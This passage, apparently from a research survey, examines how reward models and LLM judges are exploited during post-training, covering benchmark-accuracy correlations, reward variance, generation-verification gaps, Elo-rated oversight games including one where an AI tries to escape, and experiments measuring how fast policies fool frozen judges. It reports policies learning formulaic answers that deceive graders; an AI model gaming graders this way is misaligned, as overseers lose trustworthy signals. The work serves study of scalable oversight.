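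*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch with AI judges. The judges were fine-tuned to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which also provided the gold labels. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others did not. After fine-tuning, the two groups differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge on 738 test examples. But when policies trained against the non-reasoning judges, their scores rose with their own judge and fell with the gold judge, while policies trained against reasoning judges did very well with both.

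When the researchers read the answers, they found that this apparent success for the reasoning judges came from a formulaic kind of answer the policies had learned. These answers also deceived the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the default judge on a popular public benchmark. The exploitation therefore could not be seen in the gold labels, and the static test had not measured a large difference between the judges.

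### How well benchmark scores predict training results

A few striking failures don't show how accuracy performs in general. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with ten reward models, which they trained on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which made 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated

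(gold reward gained by optimising the imperfect reward model) ÷ (gold reward gained by optimising the gold one)

The Spearman rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on *RewardBench* was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

Using test answers written by the same model that later goes through training did not clearly improve the prediction. The correlation was 0.65 for PPO, a change within the margin of error, and fell to 0.64 for best-of-n. Using more answers per prompt improved the prediction. Matching the subject helped only for best-of-n, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts. For PPO this correlation was 0.15, perhaps because training on one type of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

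The overall correlations may make accuracy look like a better measure than it is. Reversing labels at random mostly makes a reward model noisier, and a single accuracy figure is well suited to ranking reward models by noise. The design did not deliberately give any reward model a concentrated flaw like Grader A's.

Frick and colleagues used nine public reward models, which presumably differ in more ways. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each one, they trained a copy of Llama to prefer the highest-scoring answer over another of the 16, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena with some untrained ones and collected 12,190 human votes.

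Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Scores on *RewardBench* had a negative correlation with the results. Five of the nine reward models also appear in the comparison in *Think Twice*, and they show the same pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 1173 |
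| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.0% | 1172 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 1173 |

Llama scored 1178 without any of this training, so four of the nine reward models seem to have brought no improvement. Training with those four gave slightly lower scores, but the differences are within the margin of error.

The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine reward models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is probably too high, because it was the best result among many candidate metrics. When Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, the correlation reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This fits the example of Grader A, whose only flaw was not visible in its average.

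However, DPO is a mild test of exploitability. Llama generated all the training answers before DPO training began, so the policy could not try new answers during training and learn which ones the reward model would score highly. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms such as PPO may cause more overoptimization and require different qualities in a reward model.

Reward models' benchmark scores are only weakly linked to training results. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites work by Ivison, Kim, Wen and their colleagues that attributes this to limitations of the reward models, such as reliance on spurious correlations. But even a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a poor policy.

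### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues argue that a reward model must also give clearly different scores to the answers that the policy tends to write. They measure this by the reward variance

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while variance depends on the size of the difference. For example, a reward model could rank every possible answer correctly but give scores between 0.500 and 0.501 to everything the policy usually writes, and save its large differences for answers that the policy almost never writes.

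The paper's main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum grows in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. A low variance makes the gradient, which determines how the algorithm adjusts the policy, almost zero. The gradient also can't grow quickly, because its own rates of change are tiny. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps, but the experiments use ordinary algorithms.

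The best grader depends on the policy, because variance does. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction. One grader gives a high score only to the induction proof, and another only to the contradiction proof. A policy that often tries induction and almost never tries contradiction will learn quickly from the first grader and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true of a policy that often tries contradiction and almost never tries induction, so no ranking of the two graders by accuracy alone could be right for both policies.

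In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth was 100% accurate because it ranked all answers exactly as the gold standard did, but the differences between its scores were much smaller. Its scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. The gold reward rose significantly more slowly with the 100% accurate model than with less accurate ones.

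After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the other models' answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included an accurate reward model with artificially low variance. The average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation than either alone, at 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, so the exact values matter less than the finding that the policy improved slowly with a reward model that ranked answers perfectly. In another experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed between policies.

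A grader whose scores hardly vary gives the policy little help in finding either right answers or exploits. A disappointing policy may therefore mean that the grader was exploitable or only that the training signal was weak. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether the false-acceptance mass has risen. Low accuracy combined with high variance is more dangerous. One small public reward model had low accuracy and the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in its own score, but this did not lead to a higher gold reward.

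### When accuracy is informative

Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable, because more accurate reward models are usually less prone to hacking. A less accurate reward model that trains the policy faster helps most early in training. If training continues for long enough, the gold reward levels off sooner with such a model and may fall. For best-of-n sampling, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, since the method depends only on how the answers are ranked.

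Imperfect accuracy is also most useful for predicting performance in best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well reward models perform in this setting. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. A likely reason is that best-of-n only selects among answers the starting policy already writes, so the grader scores fewer unfamiliar outputs.

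For the same reason, accuracy should be more informative when the test answers resemble the policy's. Among Wang's twelve combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUC on the starting policy's own answers was associated with less exploitation later (Spearman −0.69). Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from matching the test answers to the policy's, but their reward models differed mainly in the amount of label noise.

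The type of mistake matters as well. The rule-based verifiers of Huang and colleagues made many mistakes, but almost all were rejections of right answers, which slow down learning without giving the policy anything to exploit. A benchmark that reports precision and recall separately is therefore more useful here than one that reports only accuracy.

*PoEM* (2026) tries to predict the trained policy instead of relying on an accuracy score. It does this by combining policies already trained on other reward models. To predict the effect of a reward model with 8 billion parameters, it combined five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same developers. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the policy trained on the large reward model than a policy from a second training run with that reward model was.

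The smaller reward models scored only 61 to 76 on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 84 for the large one. But among answers to the same prompt, a weighted sum of the smaller models' scores explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores. Nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. The smaller models learned from the same preference data as the large one, so they may share many of its flaws. This method therefore works best when someone has already trained policies on closely related reward models, and a developer with a new kind of grader may not have any such policies.

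## Skill at producing answers and skill at judging them

The capability gap here means a skill score of the grader minus a skill score of the policy. Judging answers takes different skills from producing them, so the gap can be positive or negative depending on which skills we compare. Many people instead have in mind one overall score per model, such as its rating on a public leaderboard. The choice of skills matters when a developer with a new kind of grader has neither a suitable benchmark nor any trained policies to learn from, and may be tempted to simply choose a grader that is more capable than the policy.

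### Four skills

At least four skills matter when a policy trains against a grader: solving the task, judging honest attempts, producing persuasive wrong answers, and detecting persuasive wrong answers. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, but nothing has selected them for getting past a grader. A policy can produce persuasive wrong answers without intending to deceive, as in the case of the policy that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

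Suppose we could measure all four skills on a common scale from 0 to 100, and one policy and one grader got these invented scores:

| Skill | Policy | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | 70 | 60 |
| Judging honest attempts | 65 | 80 |
| Producing persuasive wrong answers | 75 | 40 |
| Detecting persuasive wrong answers | 50 | 55 |

The same two models then have several capability gaps:

| Grader's skill minus policy's skill | Gap |
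|---|---|
| Solving − solving | 60 − 70 = −10 |
| Judging honest attempts − solving | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Judging honest attempts − judging honest attempts | 80 − 65 = +15 |
| Detecting − producing persuasive wrong answers | 55 − 75 = −20 |

A developer would call the grader weaker than the policy after comparing how well they solve problems, but stronger after comparing how well they judge honest attempts. Early in training, the policy's mistakes are mostly honest, so the number the grader accepts depends largely on its skill at judging honest attempts. Training then reinforces the mistakes the grader accepts, and the gap of −20 becomes more important.

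Skill at producing answers and skill at judging them are hard to measure on a common scale. A model that solves 70% of problems and judges 80% of answers correctly isn't necessarily better at judging, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right when half of the answers are correct. To deal with this, some researchers measure how much a judge improves a set of answers by selecting from it, and others have models compete and calculate ratings from the results.

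### Measuring judges by the answers they select

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared a model's skill at writing answers, telling whether an answer has flaws, and writing a critique that points out a flaw. They trained each model on all three tasks together, so that differences between the scores could not come from using different models. The score for writing was the average quality of one answer. To score the other two skills, they had the model write two answers and measured the quality of the one it preferred, based on its yes-or-no judgement of flaws for one skill and on how serious a flaw its critiques had found for the other. Humans decided whether each critique was valid, except on the artificial tasks, where a program did.

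Selecting the better of two answers helped in both cases, except when a model could not do the task at all. Yes-or-no judgements worked better for summaries and a logic puzzle, while critiques worked better for adding six-digit numbers and reading comprehension. On summaries, critiques were worse even after humans had removed the invalid ones, so the models apparently detected flaws that their critiques left out. A human rater relying on these critiques would miss those flaws. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

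Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the same idea into a general definition. Let J be the average quality of a set of answers, f the model that writes them and g the model that judges them. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(answers from f, reweighted by g's scores) − J(answers from f)

The simplest reweighting discards every answer that scores below a threshold. In the earlier example, 60% of the Start policy's answers are right, and out of every 100 answers the grader accepts 48 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 48/58 or 83% are right, so the gap is 23 percentage points over the original 60%. The relative gap divides this by the largest possible improvement, which is 40 points for Start, and comes to 0.57. Song and colleagues introduced the relative version because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point,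 and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

The generation-verification gap measures how useful the judge is as a filter for a particular model's answers. Despite its name, it isn't the difference between two skill scores. A judge can therefore be worse than the policy at solving the task and still have a positive gap, as long as it scores right answers higher than wrong ones on average.

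A large gap doesn't make a grader hard to exploit either. On the previous section's test set of 1,000 answers, Grader A accepted every answer with an invented citation. Yet filtering with Grader A would raise accuracy from 50% to 96%, while filtering with Grader B, which is much less exploitable, would raise it to 91%.

### How the gap changes with the task and the models

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but the reason varies. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between finding and checking. A computational gap means that a solution takes much more work to find than to check, as with many puzzles. A factual gap resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. An aesthetic gap means that someone can recognise good writing without being able to produce it. This gap is the hardest to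 measure because there is no objective gold label.

Song and colleagues tested base models (models without further training to follow instructions) from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps they measured are mostly of historical interest. On maths problems, the smallest models had no positive gap when they judged their own answers. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. When one model judged another's answers, the gap increased with the size of the judge and decreased with the size of the writer.

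A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular judge. Sudoku solutions are much easier to check than to find, but on 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest models gained anything from checking their own answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing. The researchers suspect that the smaller models' training data included plenty of maths checking but little sudoku checking.

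Skill at judging even honest attempts isn't a fixed property of a model, because it also depends on the grading instructions. Qwen-2 1.5B had a gap of 5.3 points on maths problems when it labelled answers as correct or incorrect, but only 1.3 when it wrote out its reasoning before a yes-or-no verdict. Combining the labels with written-out scores from 1 to 10 raised the gap to 7.7.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that GPT 5.4 got 50% right when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. The average of those two rates is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

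The two results are compatible because the judges saw different wrong answers. In the trivia experiment, models judged their own mistakes, and a model that recalls a wrong answer will probably also judge it correct. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves. They point out that a model asked for the capital of France can reject an absurd answer, such as a fruit, far more easily than a plausible one, such as London. This suggests that testing a grader on randomly chosen false statements would understate the danger from facts that both the grader and the policy have wrong.

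Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of the problem, the model writing the answer and the model judging it. They had 15 models write 64 answers to each of about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model then judged a sample of all the models' answers without seeing the reference answers.

Harder problems mainly made judges reject more correct answers. The share of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently with difficulty. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the answer they were judging, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

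Stronger models made mistakes that were harder for judges to catch. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on maths, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for answers from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which may account for part of the difference, but nearly all judges showed the same overall pattern. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, whereas stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

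This happened without any training against the judge, so a false-positive rate of 83% is not evidence of reward hacking. It also doesn't always mean that the judge accepts more wrong answers overall. If the weaker writer were wrong 60% of the time and the stronger one 20% of the time, the false-acceptance mass would be 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.19 for the weaker writer and 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.17 for the stronger one. The stronger writer's lower error rate offsets the higher rate at which the judge accepts its errors. Training against the judge could remove this advantage by making accepted mistakes more common.

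The gap between recognising a fact and recalling it also changes during training. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed quickly, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

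When the researchers then changed a fact in the training data, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made similar mistakes about real events. They more often wrongly accepted a song as the holder of a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random top-ten song. A grader with this weakness may answer every question correctly itself and still accept outdated answers from a policy.

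Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on their own filtered answers. The gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds, because the models had learned what they could from their own judgements. Their answers also became less varied, possibly because they had settled on wrong answers to some questions. A gap measured before training can therefore overstate how much the same kind of judging will help later.

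### When producing outruns judging

A grader as capable as the policy may be inadequate if judging answers is sometimes harder than producing them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) looked for this pattern by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on two versions of each task, writing a response and picking the correct one from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at picking, and on 7 of those, both models did.

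This shows that our experience with people is a poor guide to these models. We normally expect someone who writes an excellent summary to recognise a bad one, and the models often failed to. Because the comparison is with people, it doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at writing in absolute terms.

GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were about a different topic, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. People did about equally well in both cases. The models are old and newer ones would probably do better, but a score for judging can still depend heavily on which wrong answers the test includes.

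The high scores for writing may also partly reflect persuasion. Crowd workers decided whether each response was correct, and when they compared responses directly, they often preferred GPT-4's because they were longer and more elegant. Length and elegance could also have led them to overlook mistakes, so it is hard to separate solving the task from sounding convincing when humans are the graders.

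Saunders and colleagues tested human raters on answers that other people had written to be misleading. Raters found about 50% more of the planted flaws when they could read a model's critiques, so they must have missed at least a third of the flaws without them, even though the texts were short and the task was not especially hard.

### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Unlike these studies, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's skill at producing persuasive wrong answers on the same scale as another model's skill at detecting them. Models played games against each other in which one player, called Houdini, tried to get past oversight and the other, the Guard, tried to stop it. Each model played both roles where possible and received a separate rating for each.

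The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins 50% of games. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven, or 9%. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted the observed win rates between all pairs of models.

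They then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected three phases. Below some general rating g₁, a model can't play the game properly, so small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher value g₂, skill at the game rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows. In symbols,

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
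E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

where α is the number of game points that a model gains for each general point. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed all three phases. In other games, the researchers used a simpler line when the data did not justify the full curve.

They fitted these lines to four games that resemble oversight:

| Game | Houdini's rating as general rating rises | Guard's rating as general rating rises | Estimated success of nested oversight at a general gap of 400 |
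|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate in front of a judge | Stays about level | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code, about hidden flaws in programs | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a role-play about an AI trying to escape | Stays about level | Rises | 9.4% |

The effect of a gap in general rating therefore depends on the game. Suppose that in one game, a Guard's rating rises by 1 point for every point of general rating and a Houdini's rises by 0.2, while in another game these slopes are reversed. In both games, a model with a general rating of 1200 has a rating of 0 in either role.

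| General ratings | Guard wins if Guards improve faster | Guard wins if Houdinis improve faster |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1200, Houdini 1400 | 44% | 24% |
| Guard 1400, Houdini 1600 | 67% | 11% |

The general gap is 200 points in all four cases. As both models improve, the Guard becomes more likely to win in one game and less likely in the other. So even if a developer keeps the same gap between each new policy and its grader, the grader's chance of winning may still fall.

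Even a rating for a specific role can combine several skills. In the programming game, better models got higher ratings as Houdini mainly because more of their altered programs worked as the rules required. Once a program worked, a more capable Houdini was no more likely to fool the Guard. The steep slope was therefore mostly due to skill at the task rather than at deception.

Nested oversight replaces one large capability gap with several smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose each point of general rating adds one point of game rating in both roles, and the target is 400 general points ahead of the first Guard but has the same rating in the game. Overseeing the target in one step succeeds 50% of the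 time. With two steps, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each game and wins 76% of the time, which gives 58% overall. Three steps give 56%, because the additional chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates in the table of games this way, using the fitted lines and the best number of steps. They did not observe complete chains of oversight. The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, random players almost never win.

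The researchers prompted the models to act as opponents and did not train them to win, so a Houdini rating in this study is closer to a starting policy's skill at getting past oversight than to the skill it could gain by training against a fixed grader. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of general capability, partly because people vote for answers they like.

### Win rates that no rating reproduces

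Giving each model one rating per role still assumes that the ratings are enough to predict who beats whom. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same Elo rating, so the formula would give rock a 50% chance of beating scissors, when it always wins.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a real example from the game of Go. Two of the players were versions of the program AlphaGo, one using a network that evaluates positions (the value network) and the other a network that suggests moves (the policy network). The third was another program, Zen. Each cell shows how often the player in the row beat the player in the column, followed by the Elo prediction in brackets:

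| | Value network | Policy network | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | – | 0.7 (0.41) | 0.4 (0.58) |
| Policy network | 0.3 (0.59) | – | 1.0 (0.67) |
| Zen | 0.6 (0.42) | 0.0 (0.33) | – |

The value network usually beat the policy network, the policy network always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value network. No single rating can represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. In two of the three pairings, the fitted Elo ratings were higher for the player that lost more often.

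Balduzzi and colleagues also give the exact condition for Elo ratings to reproduce a set of win rates. Write p_AB for the probability that A beats B. For any three players,

log(p_AB/p_BA) + log(p_BC/p_CB) + log(p_CA/p_AC) = 0

This is stricter than having no cycles. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so Elo requires odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% win rate. If A beats C only 60% of the time, we can still rank the players as A, B, C, but no Elo ratings reproduce all three win rates.

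It is unclear how common true cycles are. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as usually having both a ranked part and a cyclic part. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) acknowledges cycles in video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2. However, it argues that real games are generally like the 60% example, which has a valid ranking but no accurate Elo ratings.

Policies and graders can cause the same problem without forming a circle. Imagine two policies and two graders, with these shares of each policy's wrong answers accepted:

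| | Grader that checks arithmetic | Grader that checks citations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that invents citations | 80% | 10% |
| Policy that makes arithmetic mistakes | 10% | 80% |

Both policies and both graders average 45%, so any method that gives each policy one score for persuasion and each grader one score for detection would have to treat the four pairings alike. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally, for agents and tasks, that average scores explain the results only if every result equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty.

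They also propose fixing this by giving each player a few additional numbers that describe its style. With two such numbers per player, the predicted favourite was correct in all three Go pairings. But estimating these numbers requires results from many pairings, and a developer with one new policy and one new grader has no such results.

### How far general capability helps

Defenders of a single score can reply that a model that is better at maths is usually better at programming and at judging too, so a general score might be a good enough substitute for separate ones. Across all problems, Zhou and colleagues did find a strong correlation between how well a model solved problems and how accurately it judged answers, and they cite several earlier studies with similar results. In all four of Engels and colleagues' games, the Guard's rating rose with its general rating.

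If general capability correlates strongly with judging skill, a general score is reasonable evidence that a leading model will judge better than a very small one, but weak evidence about two models of similar capability, such as a policy and a grader from the same generation. For example, if the two traits have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, a model that is two standard deviations ahead of another in general capability has about a 0.2% chance of being the worse judge. If it is only half a standard deviation ahead, the chance is about 23%.

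The correlation is also weakest on hard problems, where a good judge would be most valuable. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy stopped improving at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard knowledge and reasoning problems, more capable models were hardly better judges. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o was not much more useful than with a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

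Even a perfect correlation would not settle the most important question, which is whether the policy's skill at persuasion exceeds the grader's skill at detection. If both skills rise with general capability, a more capable grader detects more, but a more capable policy also persuades better. Which one gains more depends on how steeply each skill rises, and the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured differed from game to game. Their models had not trained against a particular Guard, so testing whether any such gap predicts exploitation requires experiments that train policies against judges of different strength.

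## Does a capability gap predict exploitation?

Two 2026 studies trained policies against frozen judges of different strengths. Wang used his to compare two accounts of exploitation. In the gap account, exploitation depends on how much more or less capable the judge is than the policy. In the judge account, it depends mainly on the judge's own quality. If the gap account is right, a judge that is safe with today's policy may become unsafe with a better one, so developers have to keep improving their judges. A good judge stays safe for longer if the judge account is right.

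The other study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), says in its abstract that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which supports the gap account. The model of oversight by Engels and colleagues also fits this account, since it predicts success from the difference between two game ratings.

### How to separate the two accounts

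Suppose a developer trains one policy against two judges and finds more exploitation with the weaker judge. The cause could be the weaker judge's lower quality or its smaller lead over the policy, because the two judges differ in both. Training several policies against a single judge also leaves the cause unclear. If the larger policies exploit the judge sooner, this may be because the gap is smaller or because larger policies learn faster from any reward.

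A crossed design trains several policies against several judges, so that some combinations have similar gaps but different judges. Here is an example with invented skill scores, where the gap is the judge's score minus the policy's:

| | Judge with skill 60 | Judge with skill 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with skill 40 | Gap of 20 | Gap of 40 |
| Policy with skill 60 | Gap of 0 | Gap of 20 |

The gap account predicts equal exploitation in the two combinations with a gap of 20. The judge account predicts equal exploitation within each column. If E is the amount of exploitation, J the judge's skill and P the policy's skill, both accounts are special cases of

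E = a − b·J + c·P

where b is positive. The gap account requires c = b, and the judge account requires c = 0. If c lies between the two, both the judge and the policy matter, but the judge matters more. The formula assumes that each skill has a steady effect, so it would miss a sudden change at the point where the policy overtakes the judge.

### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

Wang's two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After a short round of training on worked solutions, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset, and the larger solved 61%. The smaller policy trained against seven judges and the larger against five, giving 12 combinations, or cells. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each cell had two to four runs with different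 random seeds.

He defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The AUC here is for the judge's ranking of the starting policy's own answers. With an AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33, for example, the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. The two terms are not really on a common scale. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a logit of zero, so this formula would put it 0.71 ahead of the smaller policy.

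To measure exploitation, he calculated the fooled fraction

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. It is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. When the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so the fooled fraction was about 0.81. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and measures how deeply the policy exploits the judge. The onset is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows, and measures how quickly. Wang used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. The lower one is more useful for the strongest judge, whose plateau was below 0.5.

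### Smaller gaps, less exploitation

Before running most of the experiment, Wang picked two pairs of cells to compare at the 0.5 threshold. He added the comparisons at 0.3 and of the plateaus later. In each pair, the first cell has the larger gap but the weaker judge:

| Policy and Qwen judge | Gap | Judge's AUC | Onset at 0.3 | Onset at 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | Step 17 | Step 26 | 0.82 |
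| Pair 1: 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | Step 45 | Step 90 | 0.41 |
| Pair 2: 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | Step 14 | Step 19 | 0.98 |
| Pair 2: 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | Step 23 | Step 37 | 0.65 |

According to the gap account, the first cell in each pair should show later and shallower exploitation. The opposite happened on every measure in both pairs. In the first pair, the policy with the larger gap reached the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner.

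Four judges trained both policies, so we can also see what happens when only the policy changes. The table calculates the gaps from Wang's AUC and accuracy figures:

| Judge | Gap with 0.5B policy | Gap with 1.5B policy | Plateau with 0.5B policy | Plateau with 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 1.87 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
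| Qwen 7B | 2.75 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

For the smaller policy, replacing the weakest Qwen judge with the strongest raises the gap by about 1 and lowers the plateau by 0.60. Replacing the smaller policy with the larger one lowers the gap by 1.3 to 1.5, so under the gap account the plateau should rise a lot. But it fell with three of the judges and rose by 0.04 with the fourth, and that rise disappears after correcting answers that the grading program had misread. The plateau had almost no room to rise with the weakest judge, but it did have room with the other three. In the formula above, c therefore looks much closer to 0 than to b.

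It is less clear whether a larger policy exploits a judge faster. With the strongest Qwen judge, the larger policy reached the 0.5 threshold in about half as many steps as the smaller one. Under Wang's preregistered decision rule, this counts as an effect of the policy that appears only with a strong judge, but he did not adopt that conclusion because the difference almost vanishes at the 0.3 threshold. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy was slower at both thresholds.

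### What the correlations can show

Across all 12 cells, Wang calculated these Spearman correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | With judge's AUC | With capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Onset at 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

Only the correlation between plateau and AUC is clearly different from zero, but this doesn't prove that AUC is a better predictor than the gap. The two correlations with the plateau differ by −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, and Wang concludes that he cannot formally distinguish between the two accounts for either depth or speed. The true uncertainty is greater because the intervals treat the cells as independent, although many share a judge or a policy.

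More judges alone would not solve this problem. For any one policy, the gap is logit(AUC) minus a constant, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges in the same order. The correlations differ only because of how one policy's cells compare with the other's, and the study has only two policies to compare.

AUC also depends on which policy's answers the judge ranks, and all four shared judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The judge account, measured by AUC, therefore also predicts that the larger policy would exploit the judges slightly more deeply, which did not happen either.

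### Judges of the same size

Within each family, the policy exploited the larger judge less deeply, although for OLMo the margin of error reaches zero. Size was a poor guide across families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained the smaller policy:

| Judge | AUC before training | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

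AUC ranked the judges in this table correctly, but small differences in AUC corresponded to very large differences in exploitation. AUC also failed to rank some other judges correctly. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost the same AUC as the Llama judge in this table, but a plateau of 0.82.

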